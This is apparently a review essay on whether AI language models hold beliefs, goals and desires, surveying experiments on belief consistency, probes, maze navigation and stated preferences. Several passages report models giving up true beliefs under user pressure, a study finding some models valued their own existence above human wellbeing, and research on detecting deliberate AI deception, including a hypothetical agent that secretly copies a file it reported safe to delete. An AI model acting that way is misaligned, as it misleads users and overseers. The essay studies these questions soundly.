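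Ackerman's results are harder to explain by a single rule, because the right action depended on who had seen what, who had to answer and whose side they were on. Recent models clearly have what Butterfill and Apperly call a theory of mind ability. Whether they represent beliefs as such is less certain and may vary by task. Evidence from inside the models would help, and Ackerman cites work by Wentao Zhu and colleagues suggesting that researchers can identify belief states from a model's internal activity.

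As with children, passing or failing these tests does not settle whether a model has beliefs of its own. A real inability to understand belief would show that a model had none only if Davidson's view were right. If anything, the errors on KaBLE suggest that models do have beliefs, because a model that rejects a user's false belief after checking the facts must be using some information of its own about what is true.

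## Whether AI systems have beliefs

A system can use stored information without having beliefs. A spellchecker uses stored information when it underlines a word, but few people would say it has beliefs about spelling. Accounts of belief differ on what else a system needs. Followers of Dennett ask how well an observer can predict the system's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, while followers of Fodor ask what inner representations it has and how it uses them.

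The answer may also depend on what the "system" includes. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, which is the model. Each conversation gives the model different text to work from, and programmers can add a memory and ways of acting.

### Agents with a written memory

The case for belief is easiest to make for language agents, which are programs that let a language model observe, remember and plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that such agents can have beliefs. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. For each resident, the program keeps a list of English sentences about what that resident has observed. It prompts the model to draw conclusions from the list and plan the resident's day, then adds these conclusions and plans to the list. One resident, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone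 in the town, asked them what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes something if its list contains a sentence that expresses it. These sentences have the features that Fodor required of beliefs. They can be true or false, they affect what the agent does, and the agent mostly behaves as common sense would predict of someone who believed them. The agent's inner language, in Fodor's sense, is English.

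The agents also plausibly have beliefs on most other accounts. They tend to act in ways that would achieve their goals if their stored sentences were true, which is roughly what Stalnaker's account requires. An observer would struggle to explain the agents' conversations about a party without attributing beliefs and a goal to them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge some exceptions. On Schwitzgebel's account, an agent without conscious experiences could be only a borderline believer. Philosophers who define belief by how human minds in particular work might deny that the agents have any beliefs.

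One advantage of this proposal is that researchers can read and edit the supposed beliefs. If they changed "the café closes at eight" to "the café closes at six" and the resident then set off earlier, this would be good evidence that the sentence guided its behaviour as a belief would.

But a stored sentence has no effect unless something uses it. A note in a diary is not a belief of someone who can't read it, and the sentences in Smallville affect what the agents do only because the model responds to them appropriately. The list of sentences also leaves out most of the information an agent needs. An agent planning a party, for example, relies on the model's training for the information that guests must know when to come. So the case that language agents have beliefs depends partly on whether the model itself has them.

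List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues more generally that we have good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, because a description of their algorithms alone would not capture what they can do. If we can predict a system's behavior by attributing beliefs to it, he takes that as evidence that it has them, much as the success of theories that include gravity is evidence that gravity is real. Dennett, by contrast, thinks that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs.

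List also considers the objection that AI systems are just mechanisms. He replies that a human body is a biophysical system too, and that engineers can describe a computer either as circuits or as a machine running a program. This shows that a mechanism can have beliefs, but not that any particular mechanism does. A hurricane, for example, has a useful higher-level description but no beliefs.

### Predicting words and believing things

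A more specific objection is that language models learn only about text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs, and that language models lack these. For example, when Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, what she has in mind determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

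If they are right, nobody can discover a model's beliefs by taking its outputs at face value. They also argue that models lack the beliefs a speaker would draw on. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and says so. A model, they say, has no memories about Jackson Heights or trains. It has only information about which pieces of text tend to occur together. They give several reasons:

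- Before a model can process text, a program splits it into pieces called tokens and gives each piece a number. Tokens often don't match meaningful units, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind.
- The same type of network can learn from images, proteins or brain scans, so nothing about its numbers shows that they stand for language.
- Training teaches a model to predict tokens. If it has any beliefs, they are therefore about tokens.
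- Models usually choose each token partly at random, so they can give contradictory answers to the same question.

The point about tokens concerns only the model's input. Sita also sees the same three letters whether a writer means a cricket bat or a vampire bat. Successive layers of a modern language model adjust the numbers for each token in light of the tokens around it, so the model can end up in different states when it reads about the two kinds of bat. The fact that a network could have learned from proteins also doesn't show what it has learned from language.

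The point about training is mistaken because what training rewards can differ from what it produces. Evolution rewards animals for reproducing, but many of their mental states are about food and predators. List quotes the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that beliefs might help a model to predict tokens. For example, a model that represented how train lines connect would do better on unfamiliar journeys than one that had only memorised the directions in its training text. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it largely an empirical question whether models have beliefs.

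Hattiangadi and Schoubye give an argument that is harder to answer. They imagine a community whose texts look exactly like ours but whose words mean something else. A model that learned from those texts would be identical to one that learned from ours, so it is hard to see what would make either model's states about trains. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that what a word refers to depends on its history. Someone who learns the name "Peano" from an unreliable website can still say something false about Peano, the mathematician, even if she knows nothing else about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that she must at least intend to use the name as others do. This dispute concerns what a model's states are about, and it leaves open whether some of them function as beliefs.

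Contradictory answers are a more practical problem, because a belief should affect more than one kind of behavior. Someone who thinks it will probably rain should say so, take an umbrella and turn down a bet on dry weather.

### One hidden belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models are consistent in this way. They gave nine models 500 cases of each of three kinds:

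- Given a patient's age, weight, medical history and other details, does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
- Given the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players have secret roles, is a particular player a werewolf?
- Given a description of a social science experiment, which of two conditions produced the higher average result?

For each case they asked 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, as a number or by choosing from five options. The other 13 asked for decisions, mostly with the stakes spelled out. A model that puts the chance of kidney disease at 25% should answer as follows:

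| What the question asks | Consistent answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that the patient has the disease? | About 25% |
| Screen the patient if the chance is at least 20%. | Screen |
| Screen the patient if the chance is at least 33.3%. | Don't screen |
| Will you take a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not? | Accept |
| Will you take a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not? | Decline |
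| Missing the disease is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. | Screen |

The bets and penalties have the same thresholds as the instructions. A bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking if *p* × *r* > 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of winning, or equivalently if *p* > 1 ÷ (*r* + 1). With *r* = 4, the threshold is 20%.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single hidden number, *z*, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1 and represents how strongly the model believes that the patient has the disease. For each decision, they assume:

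logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Under the formula, the model becomes more likely to say yes as *z* rises. α and β together determine the point at which yes and no are equally likely, and β determines how sharply the probability of yes changes around that point. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive because a flexible enough formula could fit any behaviour with one number.

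They estimated α and β from some of the cases and used the rest as a test. For each test case, they worked out *z* from the model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then worked out *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. One of their measures, the concordance index, is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

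Scores on this index broadly rose with general ability. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Smolin and Wilder set no pass mark, so their results don't sort the nine models into those with beliefs and those without. They compared three models more closely, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to acting on the tipping point it was given. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B followed the instructions less well, and their tipping points also depended on the wording. Models often needed a higher probability to say yes when the choice was described as a bet.

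Several further results support the idea of a single belief:

- For the most capable models, predictions remained accurate for a type of decision question, or a kind of case, that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the formula.
- Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.
- For the best models, the probability that the model stated was over 90% as good at predicting its other answers as *z* was.

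This is good evidence against the claim that models merely produce plausible text with nothing stable behind it. It also avoids the usual difficulty of telling probabilities from utilities, because Smolin and Wilder told the models what each outcome was worth. They could therefore estimate the belief alone if the models accepted those values, which may not always be so. Smolin and Wilder point out that a model reluctant to bet could be averse to risk.

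However, all 16 questions about a patient included the same details. A simple risk calculator could work out a probability from the patient's age and medical history, apply each rule to it, and score perfectly. The consistency might therefore come from repeating the same calculation rather than from keeping a belief about the patient.

Smolin and Wilder found that models' apparent beliefs changed as they reasoned. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases of each kind. The models wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, and were asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Some beliefs may therefore belong to a model in a particular conversation rather than to the model in general.

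Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They claim only that belief is a useful idea for predicting what capable models will do, at least in one-off decisions of this kind. On Dennett's account, this usefulness would be strong evidence that the models have beliefs. On Fodor's account, it would matter how the models produced their answers.

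### Beliefs that give way under pressure

People don't usually give up their most basic beliefs just because they have lost an argument. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) asks whether the same is true of language models. It defines core beliefs as those on which many others depend. Someone who stopped believing that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, would have to rethink everything that involves counting.

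The researchers told models that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that 2 + 2 = 5 and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. The models at first rejected these claims. The researchers then used up to 20 different challenges, none of which included evidence for the false claim. In some, they appealed to friendship or trust, or argued that a model merely repeats its training data and so can't know anything. In others, they seized on small concessions the model had made earlier, or criticised its style of arguing.

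They counted a model as giving way if it accepted the false claim or explicitly suspended judgement. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, with five fresh conversations for each model and claim.

All 16 models eventually gave way. The eight older models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough to sway all of them. Some of the newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals and gave way only to more philosophical arguments. A model might first concede that its confidence merely reflected its training, then agree that this applied to every claim it made, and finally withdraw the claim in question. No model took the simplest option of admitting that it couldn't answer the argument while continuing to believe that the Earth is round.

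These results show less than the number of failures might suggest. The researchers recorded whether a model gave way at least once in five conversations, not how often it did. They didn't try the same challenges on people or test whether less central beliefs gave way sooner. They also describe the procedure inconsistently, saying both that they stopped once a model gave way and that each conversation continued for all 20 turns.

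The study need not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's. Models can give consistent answers to separate questions about a patient and still change their position when someone argues with them for long enough. Giving up a belief also doesn't show that one never had it. The chimpanzees seemed more like believers because they changed their minds about a box after seeing a stone. But the stone was relevant to where the food was, whereas an appeal to friendship is irrelevant to the shape of the Earth.

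A model that says the Earth is flat may also be going along with the user. Sokol and colleagues left out answers that a model explicitly presented as hypothetical, but they accept that a model could be pretending without saying so. After one version of ChatGPT agreed that the Earth was flat, it described the horizon as an edge and the sun as circling overhead like a lamp. It might equally have done this because it had come to believe the claim or because it was telling a story. A better test would be to ask it for the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it still planned the route on a globe, it probably said the Earth was flat without believing it.

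### When beliefs and goals are both uncertain

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why it is hard to tell whether a model has changed its mind or is only pretending. They ask whether researchers can build a tool that detects when an AI system is deliberately misleading someone. To test such a tool, researchers need examples they are sure are deceptive or honest, which requires knowing what the system believes.

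Smith and colleagues think of beliefs, desires and actions as a set in which knowing two lets an observer work out the third. With animals, observers can usually guess the desires. If a hungry dog goes to a cupboard, it probably believes there is food inside. But researchers disagree about what language models want, or whether they want anything. Researchers therefore have to infer both beliefs and desires from the models' behaviour, and many combinations will fit.

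In conversation, the behaviour itself is also hard to interpret. The best evidence that someone is lying is often that she acts against what she says. A person who claims that a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it probably doesn't believe her own claim. A chatbot that can only produce text can't provide this kind of evidence. If it says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, there is no more reason to treat one statement as its real belief than the other.

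Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a test of honesty in AI models. The instructions cast the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and imply that there has been an incident that nobody else knows about. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes, but it also described the agent snapping to attention with adrenaline in his veins. At least three explanations are possible:

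| What Gemini believes | What it wants | What its answer is |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real and the documents are not secure | To mislead the President | A lie |
| The situation is real and the documents are secure | To inform the President | An honest mistake |
| The situation is made up | To write a good scene | Fiction |

MASK would count the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues think that Gemini was probably writing fiction, partly because of the stage directions. When they asked Gemini who was likely to write instructions like those in MASK, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. But it might not have considered who wrote them until they asked.

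Instructions sometimes seem to change what a model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But after most of the MASK instructions, Gemini readily gave its real identity once they told it to stop roleplaying. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have a lasting effect either, so when it was told that it was Qwen, it probably wasn't just obeying an instruction to stay in character. If that instruction really did change its belief, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said that it was Qwen.

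Researchers can also try to implant a belief by training a model on documents written as if a false claim were true. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers still have to check whether the model believes the claim. Another study found that the method works only some of the time, and less well for implausible claims.

This problem is serious when interpreting a single conversation, but less so when researchers can compare many answers, as Smolin and Wilder did. But their models' decisions were also only text. A model that chose "Screen this patient" did not screen anyone and had nothing to lose. Smith and colleagues suggest studying AI agents that write software or carry out other tasks, since these have more opportunity to act against what they say. If an agent reported that a file was safe to delete but secretly copied it before deleting it, the copy would be better evidence of what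 it believed than its report.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, often with a probe, which is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from that activity, such as whether a statement is true. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model has beliefs, because a thing can carry information without having beliefs. A tree's rings, for example, carry information about past rainfall.

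Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like:

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation usually marks true statements as true, at least where the model could be expected to know |
| Coherence | It treats related statements consistently, so it does not mark both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
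| Uniformity | It works in the same way for different subjects, such as geography and chemistry |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its answers |

A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. For example, it might respond to whether a statement resembles common sentences in the training text, as true statements often do. The requirements of coherence and uniformity help expose this mistake. The requirement of use distinguishes information that guides the model from information that is merely present, like the record in the tree's rings.

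Early probes did better on the standard of accuracy than on the other standards. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that a probe could often distinguish true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes failed on statements containing "not", which suggests that the probes had not detected a coherent representation of truth.

Later work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark came closer to meeting all four standards. They found that probes trained on one set of statements could work on others, and that changing the relevant internal activity could make a model treat false statements as true. This is evidence of uniformity and use. But they studied simple factual statements, such as which country a city is in, so their results are less informative about the beliefs a model might form about a particular patient or player.

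List cites a related study by Wes Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models represent where places are and when events happened. These representations changed little when the prompt changed, and the same ones served for cities and landmarks, which is some evidence of uniformity. The findings support the idea that models represent the world and not only tokens, but finding that a model represents where Paris is does not show how the model uses that information.

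Probes can also reveal how a model represents the beliefs of a character in a story. This is evidence about whether models attribute beliefs, not whether they have them. For example, a model might represent that Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard and that it is actually in the green one. Only the second representation would be a candidate for the model's own belief.

Failing to find a suitable representation in an AI system would not convince everyone that the system lacks a belief. Smith and colleagues follow Dennett in thinking that such a representation might be enough for a belief but isn't necessary. They compare a belief without one to a chess program's tendency to make a certain kind of attack. An opponent can learn to expect the attack even if nothing in the program represents it and the program works out each move separately. On Fodor's account, by contrast, a system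 without the representation would not have the belief.

### Partial belief and useful attribution

Belief can be a matter of degree in two ways. One is confidence, such as thinking that a patient has a 25% chance of kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder's *z* is meant to measure this. The other is how much of the usual pattern of belief a system has. A model could be completely confident that the Earth is round and still be a borderline believer in Schwitzgebel's sense.

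Current language models seem to fit this second description. A capable model generates the claim that the Earth is round, draws conclusions from it, and uses it to solve problems. But the model may also abandon the claim when someone appeals to friendship, and nobody knows whether it feels anything like confidence or surprise. If belief consists of such a pattern, there may be no further fact about whether the model really believes that the Earth is round. Language agents can have more of the pattern, because their memories persist and affect their later actions.

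There may also be no exact answer to what a model believes. Smith and colleagues point out that the same is true of people. Someone who has left her keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. So the difficulty of saying exactly what a model believes does not show that it has no beliefs.

People can also attribute beliefs without deciding whether those beliefs are real. A programmer might say that Gemini "thinks" she is using one software tool when she is using another, then correct the prompt and get a better answer. Describing the error this way is useful to her whether or not Gemini thinks anything.

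The philosopher Edoardo Datteri distinguishes several attitudes that people can have towards the mental states of robots, and the same distinctions apply to AI systems. A realist holds that the states exist, a fictionalist talks as if they did, and an agnostic leaves the question open. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take something like the fictionalist view of what models write. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence, we could read it and even learn something from it, but only by pretending that someone had written it.

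Much everyday talk about AI requires only that it be useful to speak as if the system had beliefs. An accusation of lying requires more, because a lie has to contradict what the speaker believes. If a programmer only finds it useful to talk as if Gemini had beliefs, she can talk as if its false answer were a lie, but she has not yet shown that it lied.

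## Whether AI systems have goals or desires

A lie also requires a goal, because a liar has to be trying to mislead someone. People use the phrase "an AI's goal" for at least four things, however:

- the training objective, which is the score that engineers adjusted the system to improve
- the instruction in the prompt
- the outcome that the system's behaviour tends towards
- an internal state that drives its behaviour

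A desire would have to be an internal state that represents how things are to be. A system could have any other kind of internal state without having a desire.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how the four can differ. The researchers told GPT-OSS-20B, a language model made by OpenAI, to move through small mazes one step at a time until it reached a goal square. Some mazes contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. In these mazes, the model reached the goal square in 99% of runs, but it also collected the key in 17%.

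| What "goal" might mean | GPT-OSS-20B in a maze with a useless key |
|---|---|
| Training objective | Predict text, and then give answers that score well |
| Instruction | Reach the goal square |
| Outcome its behaviour tends towards | Reaching the goal square, sometimes by way of the key |
| Internal state that drives it | Unknown |

In mazes with two equally short routes, the model collected a useless key that lay on one of them in 67% of runs, so it probably wasn't just picking up the key by accident. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and this association competed with the instruction.

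### Finding the way through a maze

An agent that fails to reach a goal may not be pursuing it, or may be pursuing it badly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore tests whether models use the abilities they have on a task, separately from how able they are. Arghal and colleagues approached the problem by looking inside the model as well as at its behaviour.

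The model received a complete map of each maze as text, so it did not need to explore. In mazes seven squares across, 97% of its moves were the best available, compared with 79% in mazes fifteen squares across. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key every time. Its behaviour was therefore directed at the goal square across many layouts. However, a simple route-finding program would do better, and few people would say that such a program wants to reach the goal.

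The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The better kind of probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. The goal position it predicted was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes.

The researchers used these reconstructed maps to check whether the model's mistakes made sense given how it represented the maze. Maxi still wants his chocolate when he goes to the wrong cupboard. Similarly, an average of 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had been as the probe showed it.

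That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In an open maze, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a move that is wrong in the real maze can easily be right on an inaccurate map. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one (87% against 83%), which is odd if the reconstruction shows what the model was acting on. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they limited the probe to one square for the goal's position and one for the model's. The fit improved when they allowed several candidates for each, but more candidates would improve the fit of almost any behaviour.

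Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the first five right 7% of the time based on the model's activity before the written reasoning began, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model may have had a rough plan by then, but a probe that detected only the general direction of the goal would also beat guessing, because several moves in a row often go the same way.

To test whether these internal states drove behaviour, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only when they did so at the text of the maze or immediately before the answer. Replacing every layer at the text of the maze is much like giving the model a different maze. They accept that they have not established a causal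 link between the internal states and the model's behaviour.

Even a clear causal link would not by itself show that the model has a desire, because a state that represents where the goal square is has the direction of fit of a belief. A probe would presumably find the same square if the prompt told the model to avoid it. Researchers looking for something like a desire could find an internal state that differs between instructions to approach the square and instructions to avoid it, then test whether changing that state turns approach into avoidance.

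### Goals that models choose

In the mazes, the prompt set the goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals within a game. In each round, the player picked one of six potions and tried to brew it by guessing the right sequence of two or four ingredients. The researchers compared five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 175 people who had played the game without any reward for learning the recipes.

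The people explored the potions gradually, and their approaches varied. Most of the models either kept brewing one potion they had already mastered or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were very similar.

Brewing the same potion makes sense for a player who wants to succeed in every round, but not for one who wants to learn. A system would also do this if it were just continuing the pattern in the earlier rounds, which the researchers included in each new prompt. The experiment is good evidence that models are poor stand-ins for people who are choosing goals, but it can't show whether the models wanted success or anything else.

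### Consistent answers about what is better

Researchers can also ask models directly which of two outcomes they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented the options in both orders and repeated the questions, because models don't always give the same answer. They then fitted a formula in which each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ²:

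P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) ÷ √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

The function Φ converts the result to a probability. A result of 0 gives 50%, and a result of 1 gives about 84%. The larger the gap between two options' average utilities relative to their spread, the more reliably the model should choose the option with the higher average.

The formula fits badly if preferences are often circular, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. If each choice were made by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three would be circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and warned that some models valued their own existence above human wellbeing.

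Their test can detect whether a model ranks outcomes consistently, but not whether it wants any of them. A person could rank 500 cities by population just as consistently without wanting any of them to grow. A model might rank outcomes by how favourably its training text describes them, or by what a helpful assistant would be expected to say. Its choices had no consequences, so its answers don't show whether it was doing one of these things or expressing a desire.

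### Working for a preferred outcome

If a model wants an outcome the way a hungry rat wants food, it should work to get it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

They first repeated the choice method with political policies and with saving different kinds of people or animals. Each model again had a consistent ranking. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them.

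The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote two versions of every piece, one for an outcome it had ranked high and one for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of three language models judged which version was better, without knowing what the sponsor had offered. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that quality could change:

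| Versions compared | How often the first was better | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to do well or not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering a preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging the model to do well helped in 25. The improvement from urging shows that the models could have written better and that the judges could have noticed. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people improved quality no more than offering nothing.

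This is good evidence that the rankings don't act as incentives in tasks of this kind, since the confidence interval rules out all but a small average effect. But even a model that wanted the outcome would have no reason to write better if it didn't believe the sponsor would pay. The models wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, so they didn't ignore the offer altogether, though they might have been reacting to the harmful content itself, as their training encourages. One could test whether disbelief explains the result by offering a reward that the model receives within the same conversation, so that it doesn't have to trust a sponsor.

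Preferences may also affect some kinds of behaviour but not others. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' stated preferences to predict their choices in the last round of economic games, when there was no later round to plan for. The predictions differed from the models' choices most consistently over how much money the models themselves received.

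Zhou and Ackerman conclude that worrying preferences are not necessarily a safety concern if they don't motivate models. That may be too reassuring, because preferences that don't make a model work harder could still bias its advice, and biased advice can do harm.

### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found a closer match between some models' stated preferences and their behavior. The researchers first asked three Anthropic models what they would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 more often mentioned AI and creativity.

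Each model then explored a virtual building through text. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The model toured all four rooms before choosing where to go and what to read.

In a second version, the model had to pay 20 coins to enter its favourite room and 2 to enter the room with criticism. In a third, it received 2 coins for entering its favourite room and 20 for entering the room with criticism. The table shows what share of the letters each model read came from its favourite room. A model with no preference would average about 25% in the free version.

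| | Free to explore | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 acted on their stated interests when they were free to explore, but Sonnet 3.7 did not. Unlike the competition, this experiment gave each model what it had stated an interest in as soon as it acted. This may be why preferences appeared in the models' behaviour here but not in the quality of their essays.

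The payments are harder to interpret. Opus 4 still favoured a room that cost ten times as much as another, which Tagliabue and Dung see as evidence of a strong preference. But it started with 200 coins, which it could use only to enter rooms, and one payment gave it access to every letter in the room. When entering a room earned coins instead, Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the room with criticism until it had collected 1,150 coins on average. Like GPT-OSS-20B with its key, it may have learned from games that coins are things to collect.

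Tagliabue and Dung argue that if separate measures of a preference agree, they probably measure the same thing. But their two measures were not entirely separate, because the models wrote text both to name topics and to choose rooms. A general tendency to steer text towards the topic of consciousness would produce both results. The experiment can detect such a tendency but can't show whether a desire causes it.

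Self-reports alone were less stable. Tagliabue and Dung also gave models a wellbeing questionnaire with possible scores from 42 to 294. Sonnet 3.7's average rose from 210 to 253 when it had to rate an unrelated dialogue before each question. Opus 4's rose from 178 to 204 when it had to answer inside a block of code.

### What an agent must contain to pursue many goals

Observers can often attribute a goal without attributing any beliefs. The goal square and the true layout were enough to predict most of GPT-OSS-20B's moves, much as infants seem to predict a circle's path from its destination and the barriers in its way. How the model represented the layout mattered only when it made errors. But to test for a desire, researchers also have to consider what the agent believes, as the sponsor's offer shows.

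In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent is good enough at pursuing enough different goals, its behaviour must contain information about how its environment works, even if its designers never gave it a model of it.

In their setting, the environment is always in one of a number of states, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. Let *P* be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The proof assumes the following:

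- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent can see which state the environment is in, and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
- The agent can pursue goals made up of as many as *n* smaller goals in sequence, where *n* is more than 1, and goals that offer a choice between such sequences.
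- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

An observer who knows how the agent would respond to every goal can then estimate each probability with an error no greater than:

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.5, an agent that is as good as possible (δ = 0) and can handle goals with 51 parts has an error of at most √(0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one would need to handle goals with 101 parts to guarantee the same accuracy. The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. If *P* is 0.01 and the best possible agent can handle 51 parts, the error could be as large as 0.02, twice the probability itself.

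In the proof, an observer gives the agent choices between two goals. For example, the agent might have a lever that sometimes opens a door. The observer asks it to choose between having the door open at most 10 times in its next 50 pulls and having it open more than 10 times. A competent agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. If the observer gradually raises the number from 10, the point at which the agent changes its choice shows roughly how often the lever works. This resembles using bets to measure someone's beliefs, and it depends on the observer knowing the agent's goal.

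Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception, because even a perfect one need not reveal anything about the probabilities. They also tested a version of their method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumptions of the proof, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments that the agent can only partly see.

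### Whether a world model is a belief

Richens and colleagues prove only that the information in the agent's world model is present in its policy, which is the full set of its responses. They do not claim that the agent uses this model to plan, or that it knows anything.

A table listing the best action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. An observer could work out from the table how often the lever opens the door, but a machine that only looked up entries would have no separate representation of the lever. On Fodor's account, the machine would therefore have no belief about the lever. On Stalnaker's account, it might well have one, because it is disposed to act in ways that would achieve its goals if the lever opened the door as often as the table implies.

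The theorem also fits Millikan's point that having beliefs separate from desires makes a creature more flexible. An agent that can choose well between many long-term goals has this flexibility. Millikan's frog lacks it and, like the agent whose goals extend only to its next action, may need no model of what its actions lead to.

The theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent is successful, but beliefs can be false. Richens and colleagues describe a variation in which the agent acts almost as well as possible according to its own model. The same method then recovers that model, including any errors. This is much closer to finding out what the agent believes, but it already assumes that the agent has a model.

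We can infer less about desires from the theorem, since the agent's goals come from outside. An agent that pursues whatever goal it receives may have an excellent world model but no lasting goal of its own. Language models also work in a far messier world than the one in the proof, so the theorem does not show that any current chatbot has an accurate model of that world.

### A devaluation test for an AI agent

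Devaluation experiments showed that some rats press a lever because they want what it produces, while others press out of habit. *Predictive representations* (2024) relates this difference to two designs for artificial agents. A model-based agent predicts what an action will lead to and how much that is worth, whereas a model-free agent stores a value for the action itself. If the outcome loses its value, the model-based agent can change its behaviour at once, but the model-free agent will carry on until experience lowers the stored value.

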